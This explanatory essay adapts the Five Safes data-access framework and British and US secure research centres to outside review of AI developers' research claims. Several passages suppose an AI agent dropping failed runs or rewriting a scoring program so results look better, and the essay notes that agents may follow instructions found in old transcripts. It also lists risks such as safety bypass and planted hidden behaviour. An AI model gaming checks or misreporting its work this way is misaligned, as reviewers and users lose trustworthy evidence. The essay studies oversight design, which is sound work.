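# Secure research data centres and the Five Safes as models for outside review of AI lab research

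## The Five Safes, and the review problem at AI labs

The Five Safes is a framework that statistical agencies use to decide who may analyse confidential data, and on what terms. It divides the decision into five parts: the project, the people, the setting they work in, the detail of the data, and the outputs they take away. It is usually used in secure research centres, which are physical or remote facilities where approved outsiders can analyse the data but not remove it. In the UK these are often called trusted research environments. Companies that train advanced AI models face a similar problem. Much of their research relies on material they keep private, and an outsider who wants to check a finding needs some way to see that material without taking it away.

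### Records too detailed to publish

The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) collects information from people and businesses and publishes it mostly as totals and averages. The published tables are built from microdata, which contain one record per person or firm. An economist studying whether firms that spend more on research become more productive needs each firm's research spending and productivity rather than national totals, and ONS collects the two in separate surveys. ONS can join the surveys because they use the same reference numbers for businesses, but the joined record reveals more about each firm than either survey does alone.

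ONS can remove identifying details from social survey data and place the file in an archive. Ritchie (2008), in *Secure access to confidential microdata*, explained that this rarely works for business and health data because anonymisation tends to destroy the information researchers need. For example, a dominant firm in a small industry is recognisable from its turnover alone, but a file without turnover is of little use to an economist.

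The US Census Bureau also pledges confidentiality to those who answer its surveys and censuses, and Title 13 of the US Code makes it illegal to disclose confidential information from them. The Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) adds that if confidential records got out, even by accident, people and firms would probably cooperate less with later surveys.

In Britain, ONS's secure research centre, the Secure Research Service (SRS), gives accredited researchers access to unpublished data, without direct identifiers such as names, for research in the public good. It began in January 2004 as a pilot called the Virtual Microdata Laboratory (VML), which was open to ten academics. ADR UK, which helps to fund the service, counts over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time, in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). In July 2026 the service had 868 current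 projects, 254 of them begun in the previous twelve months, and offered 149 datasets. ONS intends to run the service indefinitely, according to its *Important update on the future of the Secure Research Service*.

The American counterpart is the network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), which the Census Bureau runs with partner institutions. Researchers use the centres to analyse data from surveys and censuses of households and businesses, records that link employers to employees, and administrative files from federal and state agencies. When the network opened its twentieth location, in Wisconsin, it had about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects (Census Bureau, 2015). The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* reports 37 centres as of February 2026, and the bureau counts over 50 partner organisations, including universities, non-profit institutes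 and government agencies.

### Five questions

In early 2003, the ONS board received a proposal for what became the VML. It came with a scheme that divided the management of confidential data into four parts: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. Green and Ritchie (2023) describe the scheme's later history in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. By 2008, ONS had added a fifth part, safe data, so that the scheme could also describe files it released openly. People called it the "ONS security model" or "VML security model" until the early 2010s, when a New Zealand researcher suggested the name "Five Safes". Statistical offices in Australia, Canada, Mexico and Norway now use the same terms to describe their own centres.

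Each control comes with a question for the custodian, the body that decides who gets access and what it may release. Green and Ritchie phrase the questions roughly as follows.

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? The custodian looks at the purpose, the law, the ethics, the likely benefit, and what will happen to the data when the project ends.
- Safe people: how far can the custodian trust the users? This covers technical skill, training in handling confidential data, and whether the users are likely to follow procedures.
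- Safe settings: how much protection does the environment give? Storage, physical restrictions and computer security all count, and so does the chance that somebody would notice an authorised user's mistake.
- Safe data: is the level of detail right? The project needs enough to go ahead and should get no more than that.
- Safe outputs: how much risk is there that the results will breach confidentiality? An output is disclosive if someone could learn from it what the custodian must protect. If a table gives the combined sales of two firms, each can subtract its own figure and read off the other's.

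When ONS planned the VML, it always assumed that the data were inherently unsafe and designed the other four controls accordingly, as Ritchie wrote in 2008. But the word "safe" can lead people to treat each control as a pass-or-fail test, so that a system with one "unsafe" element has failed. Green and Ritchie date this misreading to the early 2010s.

### Controls as scales

Green and Ritchie treat the five controls as scales that the custodian sets together. The custodian can reduce one to zero, provided that the combination still protects the data. They illustrate this with a single dataset released in three ways.

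| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Protection in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Controlled use in a secure research centre | High: application with human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: removal of identifiers only |

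The custodian of open data cannot control how people use it, so all the protection has to come from what is left out of the file. In a secure research centre, most of the protection comes from controls on the researchers and their work, so they can see nearly everything. A licensed download falls between the two. The custodian has some confidence in its users but expects mistakes that it will never hear about, so it removes some of the detail. Researchers in the SRS routinely use files with only the names removed, which would be reckless to put on a public website.

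A custodian therefore cannot judge one control without knowing how the others are set. The website *The Five Safes* makes this a condition of using the framework, though critics complain that the scales have no units of measurement. The controls have no required order. Ritchie has suggested leaving the level of detail in the data until last, once the custodian knows who needs the data, why, and how they will access it. Green and Ritchie also allow for the opposite case, where the level of detail is fixed and the custodian has to adjust the other controls to suit it. Reviewers of AI research may often be in that position.

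### Two flows of information

In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, the statisticians Bailie and Gong (2025) distinguish two flows of information that the list of five tends to hide. Data goes from the agency to the researcher, and outputs later go to the general public. The people and data controls apply to the first flow, and the outputs control applies to the second. Project and setting are conditions on how the information travels.

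Social scientists who want to use a secure research centre apply with a project, and the agency decides which records they may see and where. After the analysis, they apply again to take their findings out. In this step, called the output check, the agency inspects everything they want to remove from the centre and decides what to release.

Other kinds of access leave one of the gates open or remove it. Open data goes directly to the public, without first going to a chosen researcher. Registered users pass some vetting before they download a file, but the agency has no direct say in what they publish. Bailie and Gong also describe an arrangement in which the researcher never sees the real records. The researcher writes an analysis program using synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. The agency then runs the program on the confidential file and checks the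 results before sending them back.

### What an AI developer keeps back

Now suppose a developer, a company that trains advanced AI models and does research with them, is in the agency's place. It announces that a new training method halves the rate at which its model gives false answers. The announcement may be a few pages and a chart. The research record behind it is all the material left from the experiment.

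| Part of the record | What it would hold here | Why the developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | The question, the chosen measure, the number of runs intended | Rivals would learn where the research is heading |
| Prompts | The test questions and the instructions around them | Published questions can end up in later training data and spoil the test |
| Code | The programs that train the model and score its answers | Rivals could copy the method |
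| Logs | Settings, times and errors for every run, failed ones included | They reveal the training recipe and the computing power behind it |
| Transcripts | The full text of what the model received and produced | They may contain personal data or dangerous instructions |
| Model versions | Saved copies of the model before and after the new training | Anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control |
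| Results | The scores from every run, reported or not | Unreported scores may weaken the claim |

Most of these reasons are respectable. The last one is not, and from outside nobody can tell which of them is at work.

A false claim and a true one can look identical in a paper. If a team tries twenty variants of a training method that does nothing, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A paper that reports only the lucky variant looks the same as a paper about a real effect, unless the reader can see the log of the other nineteen runs. A result could also mislead because the scoring program counts refusals as correct answers, the test questions were in the training data, or the model in the experiment differs from the one customers use. A reviewer, meaning a person or body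 outside the developer who checks its research, could detect each of these problems from the experiment's records but not from the published chart. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment themselves because they would need the model, which the developer has not released.

Review is even harder when AI agents did the work. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, issuing a command, receiving the result from the software that ran it, and then issuing the next command. In an AI-produced experiment, agents designed, ran or wrote up the research, with varying degrees of human direction. Agents may have made some of the choices that decide the outcome with no person watching. An agent might drop a batch of failed runs, or edit the scoring program until the numbers improve, and the scientist named on the paper may know only what is in the agent's write-up. A reviewer therefore has to check the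 write-up against the logs before relying on it.

Reviewers can also learn less from questioning an AI experimenter than a human one. A human scientist can explain why she changed a measure partway through, but a fresh session of the model will give a plausible answer that may not describe what happened. However, every command an agent issues passes through software that can store it, while a human scientist's changes of mind often go unrecorded. An AI-produced experiment could therefore leave a fuller record than a human one, if the developer keeps it. That record would also be much longer, possibly too long for a review team to read, with confidential material scattered through it.

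Specialists in data access have so far mainly tried to fit AI into their existing categories. Green and Ritchie report an ongoing debate over whether an AI system belongs under people, settings or outputs, and cite one extensive review which concluded that the existing five controls can handle AI models. They limit their own paper to research in the public sector because, they say, operational uses, including AI modelling, raise different problems.

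### Whose secret, and what the visitor comes to do

A statistical agency such as ONS protects information about other people and firms. Firms report their turnover to ONS under a promise of confidentiality, and ONS has no stake of its own in hiding those figures from a competent economist. An AI developer, by contrast, protects its own secrets, which may include the evidence that would prove it wrong. The Five Safes framework does not correct for this conflict of interest. It is a self-assessment, as Bailie and Gong point out, so a developer that adopted it unchanged would decide who could see the evidence against its own claims.

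Agencies have sometimes faced the same temptation. *Access to business microdata in the UK* (Ritchie, 2005), an early statement of the model, described the aim of safe projects as work that "will not embarrass ONS" or damage its ability to produce statistics. A developer could use that wording to turn away any reviewer who seemed likely to find a fault. But the same paper also considered the possibility that outsiders would find significant errors in official figures. ONS accepted that risk because it judged that the gain in quality from having many researchers "stretch and twist" the data was worth some embarrassment. A developer that relies on a claim to sell its product may weigh quality against embarrassment differently.

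The visitor's work also differs. Researchers come to an agency with their own question and produce new statistics about a population. In the United States, Title 13 limits them to describing groups, and nobody may use data collected for that purpose to make a decision about a particular person or business. A reviewer at a developer examines finished research to judge whether that particular business's claim holds up, and the answer may depend on one run or one line of the scoring program. Blurring or averaging survey records can protect the people in them and leave an economist's result more or less intact, but doing the same to a research record could remove the detail the reviewer needs.

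According to the Census Bureau handbook, the people the Bureau may swear in for access to confidential data include anyone whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau's own activities. Ordinary researchers have no right to an appointment. Auditors qualify because they have a legal duty to examine the Bureau, and an outside reviewer of an AI developer would need some equivalent of that duty.

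## Approving projects and vetting people

Before a secure research centre gives anyone access to data, it has to settle what the work is for and who will do it. Ritchie and Tava argue in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* for starting with the project, because assessing it means deciding whether the likely benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy. If it does not, the custodian has no reason to go further. They also found that most of the concerns raised in an Australian government consultation on data sharing were about the project, including the worry that somebody would get data for an approved purpose and then reuse it for another.

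An economist studying whether firms that spend more on research become more productive needs confidential business records. Britain and the United States would both require her to justify the project and show that she is fit to do it. Their tests differ, and only one country's would suit someone checking an AI developer's research.

### An application in Britain

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets public authorities disclose de-identified records for research if the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, has accredited both the research and the people who will use the records. An older law allows access to some records through the same procedure.

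The economist applies for her own accreditation and can apply for the project at the same time. She receives full or provisional status, depending on her qualifications and experience. The wait is around three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for Research Access Service applications*. She must also complete training in handling confidential data. Welpton (2025), of the UK's Future Data Services programme, surveyed researchers about secure centres, and over 80 per cent of respondents valued this training. They believed it helped them prepare results that a centre could release, which also saves the centre's staff time.

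The scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects in twelve secure environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). This consultation, which closes on 23 October 2026, proposes new accreditation criteria. Researchers would need either a degree that included research methods or two years of applied research experience. They would also have to complete the training, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. Accreditation would normally last five years.

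Each project is checked separately from the researcher who proposes it. Staff at the secure centre compare the application with a standard set of requirements, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits straightforward projects itself. It refers the rest to the Research Accreditation Panel, which includes senior researchers and representatives of the departments that supply data. According to the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), the panel asks whether the project has a public benefit and analytical merit, is feasible, deals adequately with privacy, and has passed an ethical review. Applicants can appeal against the way the panel handled their case, but not against its judgement.

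The first of those questions is the public-good test, and the Act makes public interest a condition of accreditation. The economist could meet the test by offering evidence for government policy on research spending. Under its proposed criteria, the UK Statistics Authority also accepts projects whose main purpose is to "replicate, validate, challenge or review existing research", including official statistics and unpublished papers. So someone who only wanted to check another person's finding would have a recognised reason to ask for the data.

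Once the UK Statistics Authority has accredited a project, anyone can look it up in the Authority's *Public Registers*, which list each project's title, researchers, data, legal basis, secure centre and accreditation date. The Authority also publishes a summary of the applications that the panel rejects, with reasons.

The panel cut its average processing time from 19 working days in 2021, when every application went through the same process, to 1.75 in 2025. The panel's secretariat signed off 55 per cent of projects in an average of 0.63 days, and panel members took an average of 3.1 days on the others. The panel's chair, Paul Boyle, gave these figures in a five-year review, the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*, and noted that they cover only part of the applicant's wait. After approval, the Office for National Statistics took a median of 17 working days to make data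 available in the SRS in the year to September 2026. The mean was 33, because a few projects took far longer than the rest.

Many researchers in Welpton's survey nevertheless believed that getting access takes more than twelve months. This was an impression, not a measurement, and Welpton also found that researchers often did not know the stages or how long each should take. But the official figures leave out the months an applicant may spend drafting and redrafting. The Office for National Statistics warns that complex projects, approvals from data owners and periods of high demand add time.

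Projects also stay open for years, long enough for a research question to change. ONS's July 2026 figures for the SRS give 868 current projects and 254 begun in twelve months. If those numbers held steady, the average project would last about three and a half years.

### The same application in the United States

An American economist would apply for confidential data through the Standard Application Process, which Congress called for in a 2018 law. The same application is used for any of 16 federal statistical agencies and units. The economist would normally draft her proposal with the administrator of a nearby research data centre, who can tell her what the reviewers will look for.

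The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes at least five reviews of each proposal: two or more by subject specialists, and others for policy, disclosure risk and data availability. Applicants must show that public data would not answer their question and that they can finish the work in the time proposed. The purpose must be statistical, and the Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses.

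She must also show that the project will benefit the Bureau's own programmes in at least one of thirteen ways. For example, she might propose to document errors in a business survey so that the Bureau can correct them. She reports on progress every year, writes a technical report that other researchers with access could use to reproduce the benefit, and certifies at the end what she delivered. The Bureau will not release her final output until it has the certificate.

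If the Bureau approves the project, she can apply for Special Sworn Status, the legal standing that lets an outsider work with its confidential records. She must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an American institution. She provides fingerprints and documents, completes online training, goes through a background check covering her homes, jobs, education and foreign travel, and attends an interview. She then swears to protect the data for the rest of her life, and she repeats the training every year.

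The Bureau allows up to 12 weeks to review a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) gives an expected approval time of 12 to 24 weeks, depending partly on how many agencies' data the applicant needs. Applicants can submit the paperwork for sworn status only after the project is approved, and getting that status takes at least another three to four months. An economist who waited 12 weeks for approval and four months for sworn status would start work nearly seven months after applying.

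### Who benefits from the review

A developer could adopt the British public-good test with little change. A published claim about an AI model affects the people who rely on it, so checking the claim serves them whether or not the developer likes the answer. In a related argument about public bodies, Ritchie and Tava say that a minor harm to one party, such as damage to the data holder's reputation, can be worth accepting for a large collective gain.

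The American benefit test does not suit outside review of AI labs. According to the Census Bureau's February 2026 handbook, the Bureau swears in researchers to further its own agenda, and no individual has a "right" to appointment. That discretion is reasonable for an agency whose agenda is better statistics, but an AI developer could use it to admit reviewers who would improve its products and turn away those who might show that a product does not work. The ban on regulatory uses would also exclude any review that a regulator had asked for.

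The handbook separately allows the Bureau to swear in people who have a legal duty to audit it, and this ground fits an outside reviewer better. An auditor doesn't need to promise any of the thirteen kinds of benefit, because the law already gives her a purpose. The Bureau still decides whom to swear in, so her power comes from that law and not from sworn status. If an AI reviewer's only authority were a developer's version of sworn status, the developer could refuse her entry.

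Under Britain's Digital Economy Act, the Authority can also accredit people solely to see confidential information while reviewing research before publication. Their job resembles that of someone reviewing an AI lab's research, except that the research they review comes from an outside academic and the custodian has no claim of its own at stake.

### A question that changes midway

A fixed research question makes misuse easier to spot. If the economist has approval to study research spending and opens a file on household debt, staff can see at once that something is wrong. The custodian can also use the approved question to work out which records the economist needs and which results to expect.

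The Census Bureau applies the rule strictly. A researcher who wants another Census dataset, or who has a new idea within the project's general theme, must request an expansion of scope or submit a new proposal. Expansions are rare, and the Bureau allows no more than two per project. It won't release results outside the approved scope. Users of the British SRS can ask to change a live project's scope, data, people or length through an online service, as ADR UK describes in *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS*.

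Suppose an outside reviewer gets approval to check a developer's claim that it has halved its model's rate of false answers. The developer gives her the scores, transcripts and scoring program for a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 200 | 100 |
| Refusals to answer | 50 | 300 |
| True answers | 750 | 600 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 10% |
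| False answers as a share of questions answered | 21% | 14% |
| False answers and refusals as a share of all questions | 25% | 40% |

The developer's arithmetic is correct, since 10 per cent is half of 20. But the new model refuses six times as often as the old one. Among the questions it answers, the share of false answers fell by about a third. If a refusal counts as a failure, the new model is worse than the old one.

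The reviewer then notices a comment in the scoring program suggesting that refusals once counted as failures. She now wants to know whether an AI agent rewrote the measure after seeing a bad result, and whether any person approved the change. To find out, she needs the program's edit history, the agent's logs and the messages it sent to the scientist in charge, none of which the developer gave her.

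Under the Census rule, she would have to ask the developer to expand her project, which would mean revealing what she suspects. If the developer refused, she could publish only the answer to her original question, which is that the figure is right.

Some British arrangements are looser. The panel already accredits "programmes of research", so a team need not apply separately for each hypothesis. It can also approve work in stages. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) describe a project on business growth that still lacked approval from HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. The panel accredited it as an exploratory project using ONS data and agreed to consider the rest later. However, exploratory projects cannot publish outputs, and there is little demand for such projects. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes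 8 December 2025* (2025) record doubts about whether they are necessary. A reviewer could use an exploratory stage to find out what records exist, but would need wider approval before reporting anything.

A scope rule for reviewing AI research could go like this:

1. The approval names a published claim. It covers the full research record of the experiments behind that claim, including edit histories, abandoned runs and agents' logs.
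2. If the reviewer needs records from another experiment, she writes a short note explaining what she found, what she wants to see and how it bears on the claim. The custodian replies within five working days and gives written reasons for any refusal.
3. She can make as many of these requests as the evidence calls for. Her report lists every refusal and every check she made, including the checks that found nothing.
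4. She may not open records that have no bearing on the claim, or use what she reads for any other purpose.

The edit history in the example would fall under the first rule, so the reviewer could open it without asking again. If it showed that the agent had copied the new scoring rule from another team's experiment, she would use the second rule to ask for that team's scoring file, but she would not get the rest of the experiment. She would need a new approval to investigate any doubts about the other team's published results.

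The developer loses some protection under this rule because it no longer knows in advance which records the reviewer will read. A reviewer who makes enough checks will also eventually get a false alarm, even if the research is sound, just as a team that tries enough useless variants will eventually get a lucky success. A fixed question would prevent this. The third rule at least lets readers see how many checks it took to find the fault.

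The reviewer may also need access again after the project ends. The Census Bureau lets researchers reopen a finished project up to twice, for up to a year each time, when a journal's referees ask for more work. A developer that disputes a review should likewise have to let the reviewer go back to the records.

### Criminal penalties and contracts

Under the Digital Economy Act, a researcher who knowingly or recklessly discloses information that identifies a person faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The Census handbook lists maximum penalties of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Congressional Research Service notes that Title 13 itself sets a maximum fine of $5,000, but the general federal law on fines may override that limit.

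Laws against stealing trade secrets may cover the worst leaks, but for most purposes a developer would have to rely on a confidentiality contract. If a reviewer broke the contract, the developer could sue for damages or ask a court to block publication. A lawsuit could ruin an individual reviewer, but a rival company that wanted a training method badly enough might be willing to pay the reviewer's damages.

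The more important difference is who decides whether to bring a case. Public prosecutors bring criminal cases, so ONS cannot prosecute an economist for results it dislikes, but a developer decides for itself whether to sue a reviewer. Even a weak case could cost her more than she earned from the work, and she would know that while writing her report.

The British Act also contains exceptions that a developer might leave out of a contract. It permits disclosures that are ordered by a court, protected by whistleblowing law, or made for journalism in the public interest. These exceptions do not cover tax records, and a developer's lawyers would probably prefer the stricter rule that applies to them. A researcher who discloses tax records without permission has to prove that she reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful or the information was already public.

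Copying either version word for word would also stop a reviewer from reporting her result. The Act protects companies as well as individuals, and researchers can comply because they publish findings about groups. A reviewer's finding is about one named company, so she could not report it if the contract banned any disclosure about that company.

The contract would therefore have to define what is secret, such as code, saved models, test questions and personal data, and state that the reviewer's verdict and reasons are not secret. It could copy the Act's exceptions and its requirement that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, so that an honest mistake did not lead to a lawsuit. It could also cap damages.

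A lifelong duty of confidentiality makes sense for the Census Bureau, because a person's answers remain private as long as she lives. A training method may lose most of its commercial value once rivals discover it themselves, while dangerous instructions in a transcript could stay dangerous for decades. A contract could set a different period for each.

### Competitors, fees and the small pool

The UK Statistics Authority proposes four conditions for researchers, none of which concerns their employers or outside interests. Members of its panel, however, must declare their interests and withdraw from cases where they have a conflict. Researchers' conflicts matter more at an AI developer than in a statistical centre, because the developer's records come from one company and many of the people who understand them best work for its rivals. A statistical centre's records come from thousands of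 firms, and most visitors compete with none of them.

A reviewer employed by a rival would have the skill and the motive to find faults. But she would also learn how the developer trains its models, and she couldn't forget it when she went back to work. She could then help her employer without leaking a document, by steering her team away from an approach she had seen fail.

A reviewer paid by the developer might be too lenient, because a harsh report could stop the developer from hiring her again. Banning both groups might leave very few people, since much of the relevant experience comes from training large models, which few organisations can afford to do. University researchers may also have ties to the developer, such as a grant or free access to its models.

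The work could be split. A rival's specialist could suggest questions, or comment on a description of the experiment that leaves out the training method, while someone without ties to either company reads the records. The developer could pay into a fund run by another organisation. The fund would choose the reviewer and set her fee before she started, so that neither her selection nor her fee depended on her verdict. Who should choose the reviewer is a separate problem, but it should not be the company under review.

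A public register would also help if it went further than the British ones by listing each reviewer's employers and funding. Readers could then notice, for example, that the same consultant had approved nine of a developer's last ten claims, although the register would not remove any reviewer's bias.

To enlarge the pool of reviewers, a developer could borrow the British system of provisional accreditation, in which beginners work under fully accredited researchers who take responsibility for them. The Authority's proposals exclude people who review research before publication from this route and require them to be fully qualified. That precaution is sensible when there are plenty of qualified reviewers, but in AI it would keep out the people who most need the practice. Reviewing in teams would also help, because no single reviewer would need to be expert in both model training and statistics.

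### When the reviewer uses an AI agent

The record of an AI-produced experiment may run to hundreds of thousands of pages, so a reviewer will probably want an AI agent to search it. The approval has to cover that agent, but it is not obvious whether to treat the agent as a person, part of the setting or a tool.

The Australian Computer Society had raised AI systems as a new problem for the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie report a debate over whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs, with "tool" not among the choices. They allow that autonomous systems may one day need a separate category, but they see value in trying to fit AI into the existing ones because it makes people examine what the categories mean. The review they cite, by Jefferson and colleagues, puts new ethical questions under projects, training for users and staff under people, and technical limits on disclosure under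 outputs.

The present systems do not work if the agent is treated as a person. Accreditation depends on qualifications, a signed promise and the threat of punishment, and an agent cannot go to prison. The British proposals would also let the Authority withdraw accreditation from a researcher who negligently gave a non-accredited person access to identifiable data. If the agent counted as a person, a reviewer could break that rule just by using it.

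An agent also differs from an ordinary tool such as a statistics package, which runs the calculation the researcher asks for. An agent chooses which file to open next, and it may mistake a sentence in an old transcript for an instruction and follow it.

The proposed British criteria include "AI-enabled methods" in the technical infrastructure that a secure centre may provide, which in effect treats them as part of the setting. Much depends on where the model runs. If the reviewer's AI agent runs on another company's servers, every page it reads leaves the centre. If it uses the developer's own model on the developer's own machines, the records stay inside, but the company under review supplies the agent that reads them and might be able to see what the reviewer asks. The agent might also miss the same mistakes as the agents that ran the experiment, especially if they all use the same model.

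The custodian could approve the model and software as part of the setting and hold the named reviewer responsible for what the agent does, much as a senior researcher answers for an assistant. The agent would have access only to what the reviewer could open herself. The approval would state which version of the model she may use, where it runs and what it keeps after each session.

This would keep the agent under control, but it would not show that the agent does the job well. The reviewer could test that by having someone plant 20 errors in a copy of the logs. If the agent found only 12, she would know it could miss a large share of real errors of the same kind, and she could read more of the record herself.

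### Vetted people who betray trust

No background check can rule out that an accredited researcher will later sell what she has seen. Green and Ritchie give a similar example, an authorised user who sells market-sensitive information, of a risk whose likelihood nobody can know. They also doubt that training can remove "the human fondness for short cuts". On this view, vetting reassures the custodian but does little to predict what a researcher will do.

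Vetting is only one layer of protection, and the other layers reduce the risk further, though by less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one vetted researcher in 500 would try to take records out, and that the secure setting stops nine attempts in ten. Multiplying the two gives one successful researcher in 5,000, but only if the controls work independently. Green and Ritchie would object to that assumption. They point out that the chance of a mistake depends partly on the computer system, and that the system's controls depend partly on how well its users are trained. The assumption is even weaker for a dishonest insider, who may have learned which routes nobody watches. The record of actual breaches is a better guide to how much the layers help.

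Layered controls protect some of an AI developer's secrets less well. An economist can't memorise the turnover of 10,000 firms, so a centre that stops her from copying files prevents most of the theft she could attempt. But the key to a training method might fit in one sentence, which a reviewer could remember. The developer can do little to prevent that kind of leak except vet her, bind her by contract and withhold the sentence. It could often withhold the sentence without harming the review. In the example of the refusals, the reviewer needed the transcripts, the scoring program, its edit history and the agent's logs and messages. She would need the training code only if one of those records gave her a reason to look at it.

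## The secure workplace where the analysis runs

In the 1980s, according to Shen and Vilhuber's *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*, custodians commonly sent researchers data on floppy disks, to be read on a stand-alone computer in a locked room. After posting a disk, the custodian had to trust the researcher to look after it. Researchers can now work over a network on confidential records that stay on the custodian's own machines.

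### A session at a US research data centre

The economist studying research spending now has an approved project and Special Sworn Status. She goes to her nearest FSRDC, where she may have had to book a place in advance. She opens the door with a badge issued by the Census Bureau, which she must use even if she is following a colleague in. Except in an emergency, the Census Bureau handbook forbids her to let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who have forgotten their badges.

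She cannot bring a laptop, a tablet or a USB stick. The rules on phones are less consistent. The handbook lets her carry one and listen to downloaded music, as long as she doesn't call, text or go online in the lab. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* permits phones only for emergencies, and a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison bans them altogether.

The researcher works at a thin client, which is a computer without a hard drive. It displays a desktop running on the Bureau's servers in Bowie, Maryland, and sends her keystrokes and mouse movements to them over an encrypted line. The confidential files stay on the servers, so someone who stole every computer in the lab would get no census records.

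After logging in, she opens her project's storage space, which she shares with her co-authors. If she had a second project, it would have its own space. She can use Stata, R, Python and a few other packages, but she can't download anything else because the lab has no internet connection. To bring in a program she wrote at home, she emails it to the centre's administrator with a form. Bureau staff load any outside data for her, but the Bureau must first approve any data her proposal did not mention.

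The Census Bureau logs and monitors what the economist does on its servers. The US Department of Commerce operates security cameras in the lab and inspects each centre before it opens and periodically afterwards, according to the Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities*. The economist locks up or shreds her notes before she leaves. Until the Bureau clears a result, she may not take it out, even in her own handwriting, or tell a colleague outside whether the effect was positive or negative.

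On a later project, she may be able to work from home. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires newcomers to begin their first project in a lab, and some agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, do not allow home access. She would have to choose one workspace in her home and let an administrator inspect it by video at least once a year. Phones are banned in that workspace, which is stricter than the handbook's rule for the lab.

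### Rooms, pods and home offices in Britain

Researchers using the SRS may have a wider choice of workplace, depending on their data and their employer. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* sets out three levels of access. At the strictest level, researchers have to use one of three kinds of secure facility:

- Safe Rooms, at two ONS offices, which open on weekdays from nine to four.
- SafePods, which are small self-contained rooms, mostly at universities and research institutes.
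- SafePoint, a set of secure desks at the London School of Economics.

The second level adds the researcher's own office, and the third adds her home. The owner of each dataset sets its level, and a project takes the level of its strictest dataset.

A SafePod contains a desk, a screen and a camera system, with the equipment locked in a separate area, according to the SafePod Network's *SPN User Policy and Agreement*. It usually holds no data. According to ADR UK's *The SafePod Network*, researchers in most cases connect to the data owner's computers, much as they do in an American lab.

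A researcher can work from an office or home only if her employer has an agreement with ONS. The number of these agreements rose by 20 in a year, according to ADR UK's *Data access across the UK*. The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* limits work on campus to a room that ONS has approved, and rules out the staff restaurant and coffee lounge. At home, she must connect through her employer's secure network from an address registered with ONS. She cannot connect from abroad, and she may use her phone only to receive login codes.

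ONS's *Management information* (2026) lists the software available in the SRS, which includes Python, R, Stata, SPSS and Microsoft Office. Researchers have to submit a request to bring a file in, take one out or copy one between projects. ONS keeps each request and its files for the life of the project and for five years after archiving it. A developer could do the same, so that both sides still had the evidence if they later disagreed about a review.

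### What a secure room cannot stop

These arrangements prevent bulk copying well, but a researcher could still photograph the screen. At 40 records per screen and ten seconds per photograph, she could capture 10,000 records with 250 photographs in about 42 minutes. Someone watching the lab's cameras might well notice. In a home office, there may be nobody to see her break the ban on phones.

The Five Safes' *Safe Settings* suggests monitoring screens to prevent screenshots, but software that blocks screenshots does not stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. No room can stop a researcher from remembering a few figures. Separate project spaces prevent two researchers from combining their files on the server, but not from meeting afterwards to compare what they saw. Logs may help identify them later.

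### Threats to a developer's secrets

An AI developer has different assets to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of letting outsiders test private AI models. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the report in May 2026 with support from Google, which develops such models. It draws on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, which together involved 39 experts, some from AI companies.

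The report has seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the model's files or by training an imitation on its answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trains its models to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting hidden behaviour.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the controls that are supposed to stop the model from giving dangerous help.
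- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake or poor protection.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible result of the other seven risks. Their matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. They count six kinds of access in their summary, but the matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means that this kind of access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The middle column below adds what a reviewer of finished research might do with each kind of access.

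| Kind of access | Possible use in a review | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Repeat the developer's test | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | Check that two copies are the same model | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Repeat the training | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
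| Settings and standing instructions | See what the model was told during the test | None |
| Training data | Look for test questions that leaked into training | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Recalculate the scores | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Repeat an agent's task | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Check which runs took place | Credential compromise, access persistence |

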